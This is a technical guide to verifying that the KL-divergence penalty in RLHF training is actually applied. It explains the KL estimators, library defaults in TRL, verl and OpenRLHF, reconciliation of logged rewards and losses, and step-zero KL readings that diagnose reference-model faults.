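# How to check that the KL penalty is active in RLHF training

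## What a KL penalty does, and what it means for it to be active

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model so that its responses score highly on a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers train the reward model on human judgements about which of several responses is better. The reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data. If the optimisation goes on long enough, the language model drifts away from such text and produces repetitive, overlong or nonsensical responses that still score well.

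As a safeguard, RLHF training usually penalises the model for moving away from a frozen earlier version of itself. The size of the penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF code as of 2026. A wrong setting or a misplaced line of code can easily remove the penalty, and the run will continue without an error message.

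### The training loop and the objective

Each round of RLHF begins with a prompt x from a dataset. The policy π, the language model being trained, samples a response y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A reward model then gives the response a score r(x, y), though in mathematics and coding the score often comes from a program that checks the answer. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the policy's weights to make responses with better-than-expected rewards more probable. The two most common algorithms are PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The next round samples from the updated policy.

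The reference model, π_ref, stays fixed during this loop. It is usually the checkpoint from which the policy started. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), which ran RLHF in several rounds, the first round used the supervised fine-tuned model as its reference, and the second used the model produced by the first.

To compare the policy with the reference model, the code runs both on the sampled response. At each position, each model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The code keeps only the probability of the token the policy sampled and takes its logarithm, which is the token's log-probability. The log-ratio is the policy's log-probability minus the reference model's, so it is positive when the policy gives the token a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative when the probability is lower. The log-probabilities of the tokens sum to the log-probability of the whole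 response, so the sum of the log-ratios compares the probabilities the two models give to the whole response.

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference is the average of that sum over responses sampled from the policy:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E over y ~ π of [ log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) ]

It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The RLHF objective subtracts it from the expected reward, after multiplying it by a coefficient β:

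maximise E over x and y ~ π of [ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Because the average runs over the policy's own samples, the penalty is large when the policy often produces text that the reference model assigns low probability, but small when the policy has only stopped producing some of the text that the reference model would generate.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) used this objective on GPT-2 and gave several reasons for the KL term. The term keeps some variety in the outputs and holds the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In the style tasks it was also part of the task itself, because the labellers judged only style and the paper relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic.

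The policy that exactly maximises the objective is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If one response to a prompt earns a reward one unit higher than another, then at β = 1 this policy multiplies the reference model's odds in favour of the higher-reward response by about 2.7. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. At β = 0 the formula no longer applies, because the objective depends only on the reward.

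Most current code holds β fixed. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL values, so for some experiments they used a controller that raised β when the measured KL was above a target and lowered it when the KL was below. In such runs, the β in the configuration file is only the starting value.

### Three estimates of KL on one response

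Nobody can average over every response that a language model might write. Training code estimates the KL from the responses it has sampled, and it does so with one of three formulas that Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, set out in a short note. Let r, without arguments, stand for the reference probability of a token divided by its policy probability. Then:

- k1 = −log r, which is the log-ratio itself
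- k2 = ½ (log r)²
- k3 = r − 1 − log r

Here they are on a response of four tokens.

| Token | log π | log π_ref | k1 (log-ratio) | k2 | r | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.20 | −1.50 | 0.30 | 0.0450 | 0.741 | 0.0408 |
| 2 | −0.35 | −0.40 | 0.05 | 0.0013 | 0.951 | 0.0012 |
| 3 | −2.10 | −1.90 | −0.20 | 0.0200 | 1.221 | 0.0214 |
| 4 | −0.80 | −1.10 | 0.30 | 0.0450 | 0.741 | 0.0408 |
| Sum | −4.45 | −4.90 | 0.45 | 0.111 | | 0.104 |

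The sum over the response estimates the sequence KL. Dividing it by the number of tokens, four here, gives the per-token KL, which is 0.1125 for k1 and 0.026 for k3. Code may log either quantity as "KL", and for a 1,000-token response they differ by a factor of 1,000.

On this response k1 is more than four times as large as k3, but both figures are correct. The two estimates agree on average over many samples, and a single response is only one sample. An example with a two-token vocabulary shows this. Suppose the policy gives the tokens probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the reference gives each 0.5. The true KL is 0.0201. If the policy samples the first token, k1 is 0.182; if it samples the second, k1 is −0.223. Both values are far from the true KL, but their average, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 ≈ 0.0201. The two values of k3 are 0.0157 and 0.0269, which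 are much closer together, and their weighted average is also 0.0201. The weighted average of k2 is 0.0199, slightly below the true KL.

k3 is k1 plus r − 1. Over the policy's samples, r averages exactly 1, so adding r − 1 doesn't change the mean, and it cancels much of the noise in k1. In the four-token response, the r − 1 terms sum to −0.346, which accounts for the difference between 0.45 under k1 and 0.104 under k3. k2, by contrast, is biased. Its bias is small while the two models are close and grows as they separate.

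Schulman measured the bias and standard deviation of k1, k2 and k3 on pairs of normal distributions. With a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, against 1.42 times for k2 and k3, and the bias of k2 was 0.2 per cent. At that KL, reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value takes about 40,000 independent samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. With a true KL of 0.5, the standard deviation of k1 fell to twice the true value, while the bias of k2 grew to 25 per cent. Language-model tokens are not independent draws from a normal distribution, so these sample counts are only a rough guide.

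k1 can be negative, on a token or on a whole batch, although the KL itself cannot. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes this of the simple sampling estimate in general. k2 and k3 are never negative, which makes their logged curves look tidier but can also hide problems. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* says that k3 is unbiased only on tokens that the policy sampled. On tokens from any other source, k3 still gives a plausible-looking non-negative number, but it no longer estimates the KL.

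### Where the penalty enters

Training code can include the KL estimate in the reward or in the loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) associates the first with PPO-based RLHF and the second with GRPO.

With the penalty in the reward, the code treats the KL estimate as a fixed number and subtracts it from the reward before the algorithm sees it:

```
with no_gradient():
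    log_ratio = logp_policy - logp_ref         # k1, one value per token
    token_reward = -beta * log_ratio * mask
    token_reward[last_token] += score          # the reward model's number
advantage = estimate_advantage(token_reward)
loss = policy_gradient_loss(logp_policy, advantage)
```

The mask is a vector of ones and zeros that marks which positions count, and the advantage is how much better an outcome was than expected. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the reward model's score is added at the end of the response and the KL penalty applies to every token. For the four-token response with a score of 1 and β = 0.1, the token rewards are −0.030, −0.005, +0.020 and 0.970, which total 0.955. The third token gets a small bonus because the policy gives it a lower probability than the reference does. No gradient passes through the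 log-ratio, so the penalty works indirectly. Responses that diverge from the reference get less reward, so the update raises their probability less, or lowers it.

With the penalty in the loss, the score goes to the algorithm untouched. The code adds the KL estimate to the training loss and differentiates it:

```
advantage = estimate_advantage(score)
diff = logp_ref - logp_policy                  # gradient flows through logp_policy
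k3 = exp(diff) - 1 - diff
loss = policy_gradient_loss(logp_policy, advantage)
loss = loss + beta * masked_mean(k3, mask)
```

When the penalty is in the loss, it acts on the weights directly, through automatic differentiation. A line that blocks gradients would disable it there, though the same line is correct when the penalty is in the reward. A value of β also doesn't carry over between the two versions. The reward version subtracts β times 0.45 (the k1 sum over the response) from the score, while the loss version adds β times 0.026 (the k3 average over the response's tokens) to the loss.

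### Why a missing penalty goes unnoticed

The RLHF training loop can run without the KL penalty. The objective is still valid, and it is easier to optimize because the policy can increase reward without being penalized for drifting from the reference model. The reward curve, which most people look at first, may therefore improve when the penalty fails.

The training loss can also look healthy when the policy's responses aren't improving. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with a plain PPO implementation. The loss converged smoothly and the reward rose, but human raters and GPT-4 did not find the higher-reward responses better. They concluded that neither curve shows whether PPO is optimising correctly, and that KL from the reference, response length and perplexity (how uncertain the policy is about its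 own text) are more informative.

A logged KL curve does not show that the penalty is active, because code can measure KL without penalising it. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, part of a 2026 course, shows a GRPO run on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with β set to zero, in which reward climbs while the logged KL rises and then fluctuates. Lambert presents the run as healthy, and it is, since no penalty was intended.

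Fluent output can also mislead. Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would normally have produced gibberish, which someone would have spotted, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The model kept producing natural language while optimising for the content that should have scored lowest. The team was asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

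Some training recipes omit the KL penalty on purpose. Lambert's lecture lists recent examples for reasoning and tool-using models, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his co-authors found that a small KL term made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they settled on β = 0. A missing penalty is a fault only when the people running the training believe or report that it was active.

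### Five conditions for an active penalty

A KL penalty is active when all five of the following hold. They run roughly from the cheapest to test to the most expensive.

1. β is non-zero and the code has loaded a reference model. Some training libraries set β to zero unless the user changes it, and may then skip loading the reference altogether. *Check:* read the settings that the run actually used, and the quantities that it logs.

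2. The reference is the intended model and stays frozen. If the "reference" shares its weights with the policy, it moves at every update, the log-ratio stays at zero and the policy pays nothing however far it travels. A wrong checkpoint does the opposite and charges the policy from the start for differences that training did not cause. *Check:* read the KL before the first update, then compare both models' log-probabilities on a fixed text at the start and again later.

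3. Both models score the same tokens, and the code counts only the right ones. The output of a language model at one position is its prediction for the next, so the code has to shift the tokens by one place, and a shift in only one of the two models compares unrelated numbers. Prompt tokens and padding (the filler that brings responses in a batch to equal length) do not belong in the sum. *Check:* run unit tests of masks and token sums on small inputs with known answers, such as the four-token response.

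4. The term reaches the gradient and pulls the policy towards the reference. A penalty can have the right value in the log and no useful effect on the weights; k1 in the loss is one such case, because its gradient averages to zero, as Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed. *Check:* start with a policy that differs from the reference, remove the task reward, train on the penalty alone and see whether the KL falls.

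5. The penalty is strong enough to matter against the reward. A correct term with a tiny β satisfies the first four conditions and may still change nothing that anyone could measure. Zheng and colleagues report that Anthropic used a weight of 0.001 and saw no significant effect on training, whereas they themselves used 0.05 and found the penalty critical to stability. The two projects differed in more than this number, and β has no meaning apart from the scale of the reward: doubling every reward halves the relative weight of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's outputs, and with that scale used β = 0.03 for one summarisation task and 0.1 for another. *Check:* follow the KL curve during training, and compare it with short runs at β = 0 and at a very high β.

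## Checking the settings and the logged quantities

The simplest reason for a missing KL penalty is that nobody switched it on. Training libraries differ on whether they apply one by default, and at least one library has changed its default. A practitioner can check before training starts by reading the coefficient that the code will use. Once the policy has moved away from the reference, simple arithmetic on the logged numbers can confirm whether the penalty is being applied.

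### The settings and their defaults

TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, turns the KL penalty off by default in its GRPO trainer and on in its PPO trainer. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* gives the coefficient `beta` a default of 0.0, and at that value the trainer does not load a reference model. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* gives `kl_coef` a default of 0.05. verl, a library with ByteDance code at its core, has two on–off switches, one for each place where the penalty can go, and its *Config Explanation* lists both as off by default. OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* has the penalty on, at 0.01. According to Lambert, open-instruct, the training code of the Allen Institute for AI, now uses a fixed β of 0.05.

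| Library and trainer | Setting | Default | Where the term goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL, GRPO | `beta` | 0.0 (off) | Loss |
| TRL, PPO | `kl_coef` | 0.05 (on) | Reward |
| verl | `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward` | False (off) | Reward |
| verl | `actor_rollout_ref.actor.use_kl_loss` | False (off) | Loss |
| OpenRLHF | `--algo.kl.init_coef` | 0.01 (on) | Reward, or loss with `--algo.kl.use_loss` |
| open-instruct | `beta` | 0.05 (on) | Loss |

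verl's settings are the easiest to misread. Each switch has its own coefficient, and both coefficients are non-zero by default: `kl_loss_coef` is 0.001 and `kl_coef` is 0.005. Someone who searches the configuration for "kl" will find two plausible numbers, neither of which does anything while the switches are False. verl's guide to good practice recommends the reward switch for PPO, the loss switch for GRPO and neither for DAPO, a later variant of GRPO. But the choice of algorithm is a separate setting, so a user who asks for GRPO and changes nothing else gets no penalty. The same goes for PPO.

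The KL penalty can also be applied twice by mistake. verl describes the loss switch as a replacement for the penalty in the reward, but its note on the reference model allows for both switches being on. If both are True, the reward and the loss need separate checks.

In OpenRLHF, a coefficient of 0 disables the reference model, as it does in TRL's GRPO trainer. The example command in OpenRLHF's guide, which trains a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, puts the penalty in the loss with a coefficient of 0.00001. That is non-zero, but only comparison runs can show whether so small a coefficient has any effect.

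### Reading the value that the run used

Defaults change between releases. A reply in *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, gives TRL's default `beta` as 0.04, but the default is now 0.0. An unchanged script that doesn't set `beta` therefore loses its KL penalty when TRL is upgraded from the old release to the new one. OpenRLHF 0.10.2 renamed its settings more safely, because the old names no longer parse and an outdated launch script should stop with an error.

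The same setting can also have different defaults in different software. EasyDeL, another training library, sets GRPO's `beta` to 0.04 by default. `use_kl_loss` defaults to True in a training service documented by Huawei Cloud, but to False in verl. Documentation can be inconsistent too. verl's page lists `kl_coef` as 0.005 in its sample configuration and 0.001 in the explanation below it.

The KL coefficient should be read from the resolved configuration, which combines the code's defaults, the configuration file and any command-line overrides. The running process can print this configuration, and most experiment trackers save it with the run. It is useful to record the library version with it. Checking someone else's run requires the saved configuration, because the launch script and the name of the algorithm are not enough. For example, the original formulation of GRPO includes a KL term,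 but TRL's version omits it by default.

Memory use gives a rough check on whether a separate reference model is loaded. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter reference model takes about 14 gigabytes across the machines, so you should be able to see if it is missing. LoRA training is an exception because it may not need a second copy. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices, so the code can get the reference model by switching those matrices off.

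Two further settings in TRL determine the reference model. The PPO trainer copies the policy if the user supplies no reference model. This is usually right, but if someone restarts a run by passing in a half-trained checkpoint as the model, with no reference, that checkpoint becomes the new reference and the penalty no longer counts any earlier drift. In the GRPO trainer, `sync_ref_model`, which is off by default, replaces the reference every 512 steps with a blend of 60 per cent current policy and 40 per cent old reference. This is a published method and its use may be intentional, but the reference is then no longer frozen, so the logged KL no longer measures distance from the starting model.

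The first of the five conditions holds if the resolved coefficient is non-zero, the right switch is on, and the code has loaded a reference model. Checking the settings cannot confirm that the log-probabilities are correct or that the KL term reaches the gradient.

### Whether the omission is deliberate

Hugging Face explains TRL's default by citing several studies, including *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, that found the KL term is not essential for GRPO. Leaving it out has since become common, and the documentation gives DAPO and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* as examples. A run without a reference model also needs less memory and finishes sooner.

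Some larger projects omit the penalty. Lambert reports that the GLM-5 team did so "to accelerate RL improvement" and that the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have no reference policy. The first of his two reasons for the trend is that verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer, are much harder to over-optimise than a learned reward model. If the policy can't earn reward with nonsense, the penalty is less necessary for keeping its text sensible.

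The second concerns agents that use tools over many turns. There, a separate inference engine usually generates the responses. Its weights may lag behind the policy's, and its arithmetic differs slightly, so the policy learns from text that a somewhat different model produced. According to Lambert, this mismatch now breaks runs more often than drift from the starting checkpoint does. Recent recipes therefore discard the gradient from tokens to which the inference and training engines assign very different probabilities. This limits the mismatch within each update, but it doesn't keep the policy near the reference.

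Neither reason carries over to ordinary RLHF with a learned reward model and single-turn responses. TRL's GRPO trainer sets `beta` to 0.0 by default whether the reward comes from a learned model or a checking program, so a user who trains on human preferences gets a default supported by evidence from reasoning tasks. In such runs, there is the most reason to suspect that the KL penalty was left out by accident.

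Some recipes for reasoning models keep the KL penalty. Hugging Face notes that DeepSeek-R1 used a coefficient of 0.001. Hugging Face's sample configuration for the reasoning stages of that pipeline sets `beta=0.001` explicitly, which is necessary because the default would leave the penalty out.

The first step is to write down the run's intended settings: the coefficient, whether it is fixed or adaptive, where the penalty is applied, and the reference checkpoint. The next step is to compare the resolved configuration with that note.

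### A logged KL curve without a penalty

In the OLMo 2 run from Lambert's lecture, the logged KL rose and then fluctuated, with no penalty to limit it. The team had applied GRPO to the base model for about a million episodes, without supervised fine-tuning first.

The plot alone doesn't show that a penalty stopped the rise in KL, because KL can level off for other reasons. For example, updates shrink once the policy earns most of the available reward. Lambert also cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to find ones close to the original model in KL.

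Whether a logged KL curve shows that the penalty is on depends on the library. TRL's GRPO trainer logs `kl` only if `beta` is non-zero, so a missing curve means that the penalty is off, and a visible one means only that `beta` isn't zero, though it could be as small as a billionth. open-instruct, the library used for the OLMo 2 run, logged the curve even when β was zero.

### KL to the reference and KL between updates

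Logs often contain a second KL that does not involve the reference model. PPO makes several passes over each batch of responses (four by default in TRL), and the policy changes a little with each pass. To check whether these changes are too large, the trainer compares the policy with a recent version of itself. TRL's PPO trainer logs this comparison as `policy/approxkl_avg` and the KL to the reference model as `objective/kl`.

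The KL between successive versions of the policy can be far smaller than the KL from the starting policy. Suppose the policy is a normal distribution with variance 1, and each update moves its mean by 0.1. The KL between successive versions is then always 0.1²/2 = 0.005. After 50 updates in the same direction, the mean has moved by 5, and the KL from the starting point is 5²/2 = 12.5, which is 2,500 times as large. If the updates continued this way, a plot of the first quantity would stay flat and close to zero while the second grew without limit.

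A low `policy/approxkl_avg` therefore means that PPO is taking small steps, which can happen with or without a penalty. PPO's clipping also applies with or without a penalty, and does not replace it. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far in one update from its value under the old policy, the one that generated the batch. Hugging Face's GRPO page describes clipping as a way to stay close to the "reference policy", but the formula beside that description divides by the probability under the old policy.

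Other TRL settings have KL in their descriptions but do not turn the penalty on. `off_policy_mask_threshold` drops responses with a negative advantage and a high KL divergence to stabilise training. `use_bias_correction_kl` changes how the trainer estimates the KL term and has no effect when `beta` is zero.

You can identify an unlabelled curve by finding the line of code that computes it and checking which log-probabilities that line subtracts. If it subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities, the curve measures the distance that the KL term is supposed to penalize.

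### Reconciling score, KL and total reward

When the penalty is in the reward, three logged numbers and the coefficient must satisfy one equation:

total reward = mean score − β × mean sequence KL

If the mean score is 2.00, β is 0.05 and the mean sequence KL is 8.0, the penalty is 0.05 × 8.0 = 0.40, so the mean total reward should be 2.00 − 0.40 = 1.60. Other values indicate particular faults.

| Logged total | Likely explanation |
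|---|---|
| 1.60 | The code subtracts the penalty once, at the right scale |
| 2.00 | The code does not subtract the penalty |
| 1.996 | The code uses per-token KL (for responses of 100 tokens) |
| 2.40 | The sign is wrong, and the policy earns reward for drifting |
| 1.20 | The code subtracts the penalty twice |

At two decimal places 1.996 also reads 2.00, so print at least four.

In TRL's PPO trainer the quantities are `objective/scores`, `objective/kl` and `objective/rlhf_reward`. A fourth, `objective/non_score_reward`, holds the penalty. Hugging Face defines it as "basically" β times the summed KL, which would be +0.40 here, and defines the total as the score minus that number. Code can also store the penalty as −0.40 and add it to the score, as the pseudocode in the previous section does. Both conventions give 1.60, but mixing them by subtracting a stored −0.40 gives 2.40 and wrongly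 suggests a sign error. A reader can avoid this by checking the sign of the logged value, then computing the expected total from the score, β and the KL and comparing it with the logged total.

Hugging Face's debugging advice for PPO is that `objective/rlhf_reward` should keep going up if training works as intended, but it can also keep going up in a run with no KL penalty.

The check works only once β times the KL is well above the rounding in the log. At the start of training the policy and the reference agree, so the penalty is close to zero and the total equals the score whether or not the code subtracts anything. With k1, sampling noise can make the mean KL slightly negative, and then the total should be a little higher than the score.

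Other adjustments can make the total differ from the score. OpenRLHF clips raw rewards to the range −10 to 10 by default and can penalise overlong responses, and TRL can subtract a fixed amount when a response doesn't end properly. The sum needs to include these terms, unless they are turned off for a short test.

If the KL coefficient β is adaptive, the value to check is the current one, which can differ greatly from the one in the configuration file. In verl's source code, the controller computes KL/target − 1 after each update, limits the result to between −0.2 and 0.2, multiplies it by the number of steps taken and divides by a horizon. It then raises or lowers β by that fraction. With a horizon of 10,000 and 1,024 steps counted per update, a KL well above target raises β by about 2 per cent each time, so after 100 such updates a coefficient of 0.005 has become 0.038. Because the controller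 only multiplies, a coefficient that starts at zero stays at zero, however far the KL rises above the target.

If the log averages several steps, the equation still holds for a fixed β, but only approximately when β changes between steps. For an adaptive run, it is therefore better to check the equation on a single step.

A pass shows only that the logged total includes the penalty. The algorithm may not train on that total, since a trainer may compute the logged figure on one line and the rewards for the update on another. This can be checked by inspecting the rewards that enter the advantage calculation, which verl keeps in a tensor called `token_level_rewards`. In the example, summing this tensor over each response and averaging over the batch should again give 1.60.

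When the penalty is in the reward, GRPO runs can be checked using groups whose responses all have the same score. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and, in the usual version, divides by the group's standard deviation. Without a penalty, the advantages in a tied group should all be zero, so non-zero advantages are direct evidence that the penalty has entered, provided that no other term separates the responses. For example, if two responses both score 1, with sequence KLs of 5 and 15 and β at 0.001, their totals are 0.995 and 0.985. After the division by the standard deviation, verl's code gives advantages of about +0.71 and −0.71. A weakness of this arrangement is that the KL alone determines the update in tied groups, and making β ten times smaller would hardly change it.

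### The same check when the penalty is in the loss

With the penalty in the loss, the total reward should equal the score. In the example it should read 2.00, which would be a failure under the other arrangement, so establish where the penalty goes before interpreting the number. The equation to check is now

total loss = policy loss + β × mean KL

where the mean runs over tokens in the same way as the loss does, and the policy loss is the part that depends on the advantages.

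In the forum thread about a GRPO loss that was "always zero", the user's final KL was 0.000551 and β was 0.04, so the KL term should have been about 0.000022. The reported training loss was 0.0000217, about 2 per cent lower, so the loss consisted almost entirely of the penalty.

This happens because, with a single update per batch, GRPO's policy loss multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the policy's probability to a copy of that probability treated as a constant. The ratio is always 1, though its gradient is not zero, so the value of the policy loss is minus the average advantage. Advantages within a group average zero, so if every response has equal weight, the policy loss adds nothing to the printed value. The gradient norms in the user's log were between about 0.06 and 0.12, so the model was still learning.

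The shortcut no longer works reliably in TRL because the default loss now gives every token equal weight, so longer responses count for more. For example, if two responses of 100 and 300 tokens have advantages of +1 and −1, the policy loss is −(100 − 300)/400 = 0.5, and a KL term of 0.00002 would be too small to notice in the total.

A more dependable method is to save one batch from a point where the KL is clearly above zero and compute its loss twice without updating the weights, first with the configured β and then with β set to zero in the loss calculation. The difference must equal β times the mean KL. At β = 0.04 and a mean KL of 0.05, it should be 0.002. Dropout should be off, since its random choices would change the loss between the two passes, and the result should be kept in 32-bit precision. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers just above 0.5 are about 0.004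 apart, so rounding could hide a difference of 0.002.

If the difference is zero, the code never adds the term. If the difference is correct, the term has the right value in the loss, but its gradient may still be zero or point in a useless direction, and no logged value can rule that out.

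## The KL reading before the first update

The settings and the logged totals can look right even if the KL value itself is wrong. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, the correct KL value is known in advance at step zero, which is after the policy has generated its first responses and before the first weight update. Both models still give every token the same probability, so every log-ratio is zero, and so are k1, k2 and k3, up to numerical error.

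Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) gives an example with GPT-2. Before the first update, the policy and reference model both assign log-probabilities of −3.3213, −4.9980 and −3.8690 to a three-token response, so every log-ratio is 0. After one update, the policy's values might be −3.6528, −5.0406 and −3.2339, which would make the log-ratios −0.3315, −0.0426 and 0.6351.

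### Taking the reading

The check takes one batch and no weight update:

```
policy.eval()
reference.eval()
with no_gradient():
    log_ratio = logp(policy, batch) - logp(reference, batch)
log_ratio = log_ratio[mask == 1]
print(len(log_ratio), log_ratio.mean(), log_ratio.abs().max())
```

`eval()` puts a model in evaluation mode, which switches off random components such as dropout. `logp` should be the trainer's own function, called with the trainer's prompts and mask, because a version written for the test could be correct while the trainer's is wrong.

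The largest absolute log-ratio matters more than the mean, because positive and negative errors cancel in the mean. If half the log-ratios are +0.5 and half are −0.5, the mean is zero even though the two models disagree on every token. A large error on one token also barely changes the mean, since a single log-ratio of 3 among 1,000 tokens moves it by only 0.003.

Some trainers can produce a rough version of this reading without extra code. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, `eval_on_start=True` runs a full evaluation before the first training step if the user supplies an evaluation dataset and strategy. TRL's GRPO trainer also records `kl` during evaluation if `beta` is non-zero. It records only the average KL, so if that value is non-zero, the user still needs to run the code above.

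The first line of a training log often averages readings from several steps, not just step zero. If the trainer logs every five steps, four of the five readings in that line come after an update.

### How close to zero the reading should be

If both models have the same weights and run the same code on the same batch and hardware, the reading should be exactly zero or very close to it, even in 16-bit arithmetic, because rounding affects both models in the same way and cancels. Numerical differences appear when the two models are run differently, for example when the code splits one across more GPUs or batches the responses differently for each.

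Few measured values are available, but Hugging Face's GPT-2 reproduction provides a comparison for 32-bit arithmetic. It printed the logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities) from OpenAI's original TensorFlow code and from a PyTorch version with the same weights. The logits for the real tokens reached 132 in magnitude, and the printed values differed by at most about 0.0001. Two frameworks differ more than two copies of a model in one trainer, so a log-ratio above 0.001 in 32-bit needs an explanation.

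16-bit formats are much coarser. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers are about 0.016 apart between 2 and 4, and 0.5 apart between 64 and 128, where many of those GPT-2 logits lie. The code in Lambert's *Lecture 4* converts the logits to 32-bit before computing log-probabilities, which avoids further 16-bit rounding but can't restore the precision already lost.

The log in *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero* suggests roughly how large 16-bit error is. The user trained a new LoRA adapter in bfloat16 and logged every five steps. The KL was 0.00043 on the first line, then stayed between 0.00050 and 0.00054 for the next 21 lines, or about 100 steps. Drift caused by training would normally have grown over that time. A new adapter adds exactly zero to the model's output, so the first step probably had a KL of zero. One zero and four readings of 0.00053 average 0.00042, close to the first logged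 value. Most likely, the first small weight changes made many 16-bit values round differently, and this rounding noise made up most of the logged KL.

For small log-ratios, k3 is about half the square of the log-ratio, so a k3 of 0.00053 corresponds to a typical log-ratio of about 0.03. These two cases suggest rough limits:

| Comparison at step zero | Largest absolute log-ratio to accept |
|---|---|
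| Same weights, code, batch and precision | 0, or very close to it |
| 32-bit, different code paths | About 0.001 |
| 16-bit, different code paths | A few tenths on isolated tokens, with a typical value near 0.03 |

If a 16-bit reading is hard to judge, it helps to load both models in 32-bit and measure the KL again. The spacing between numbers is then 65,536 times finer, so rounding error almost disappears, while the effect of a wrong checkpoint stays about the same.

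A tiny negative k3, around −0.00000005, is also a rounding error. When r is near 1, the subtraction in r − 1 − log r removes almost all the significant digits. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.objectives.llm.grpo* avoids this with `expm1`, a function that computes eˣ − 1 accurately for small x.

### Dropout

Dropout randomly sets some of a network's activations to zero on each training pass. Two passes of the same model over the same text then give different log-probabilities, so the log-ratio is non-zero even when the weights are identical.

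Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, disabled dropout because it makes log-probabilities irreproducible and the KL penalty unreliable. Dropout also disturbs PPO, which uses the ratio of the policy's current probabilities to those it had when it generated the batch. This ratio should be 1 before any update, but dropout changes it. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for post-training language models, also sets dropout to zero and warns that if the log-probabilities differ drastically, PPO could clip every ratio, which leaves no gradient.

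Evaluation mode hides this fault, so the reading should be repeated in the mode the trainer uses. A zero in evaluation mode and a non-zero value in training mode point to dropout. If dropout affects only the policy's scoring pass, the mean k1 also tends to be negative. This is because the responses came from the model without dropout, which is identical to the reference at step zero, and a model on average gives its own samples a higher log-probability than any altered version of it does.

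LoRA has a separate dropout setting, `lora_dropout`, which the step-zero reading can't detect on a new adapter. A new adapter outputs zero with or without dropout, so the noise appears only after training has changed the adapter. The setting therefore has to be checked in the configuration. The forum user had set it to 0.1, which may have contributed to the KL in that log.

### Reasons for a non-zero reading

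The KL should start above zero if the reference model differs from the starting policy, as it does when developers keep the original supervised model as the reference for a second round of RLHF. The first reading should then match a separate measurement of the KL between the starting policy and the reference.

A resumed run's KL should start near the last value logged before the interruption. Zero would be a bad sign, since it suggests that the code has copied the half-trained policy as the new reference.

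The policy may also start with a LoRA adapter that supervised fine-tuning has already trained. If the code switches the adapter off to get the reference, the reference is the model from before fine-tuning, and the reading measures how far fine-tuning moved the policy from that model. That is harmless if it was intended. Otherwise, the usual fix is to merge the adapter into the base weights and start RLHF with a new one.

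If none of these applies, the pattern of log-ratios can help to locate the fault:

| Fault | Typical pattern |
|---|---|
| Wrong reference checkpoint | Large values on many tokens and a positive mean, which remain in 32-bit |
| One model in 16-bit and the other in 32-bit | Small values of both signs, which almost vanish when both models use 32-bit |
| Different prompt formatting for the two models | Values often largest near the start of the response |
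| Different position numbers for padded prompts | Zero for the longest prompt in the batch, non-zero for shorter ones |

The last fault affects models such as GPT-2 that number positions from the start of the text. Code often pads shorter prompts on the left, and Hugging Face's logits matched OpenAI's only when the position numbers passed to the model skipped the padding. If one model gets these numbers and the other doesn't, their log-probabilities differ, but only on the padded rows. A separate inference engine can also give slightly different log-probabilities from the trainer, even with identical weights.

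If the reference model is loaded from the wrong checkpoint, the policy might start with a sequence KL of 20. With β at 0.05, the penalty is then 1.0 per response before the first update, and the policy can increase its reward by imitating the wrong model.

### What a zero leaves open

The KL also reads zero when the "reference" is the same object as the policy, since the code then subtracts each log-probability from itself. An empty mask can have the same effect. In PyTorch's GRPO code, for instance, it would give a KL of exactly zero, because the code sets both models' log-probabilities to zero outside the mask before subtracting them. The token count in the code above guards against an empty mask.

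When the penalty is off, the code may never compute the KL. TRL's GRPO trainer and PyTorch's GRPO loss then leave the value out, which is easy to notice. Other code may initialize the KL to zero, update it only when the penalty is on, and log it either way, so a logged zero can mean that the KL was never computed.

Errors that affect both models equally also cancel, such as a prompt template that is wrong for both or token positions shifted by one in both. The step-zero reading is also still zero if both models omit temperature scaling. OpenAI's original code divides the logits by the sampling temperature before computing log-probabilities, and Hugging Face found in an informal test that without this step the KL rose faster than expected and performance deteriorated.

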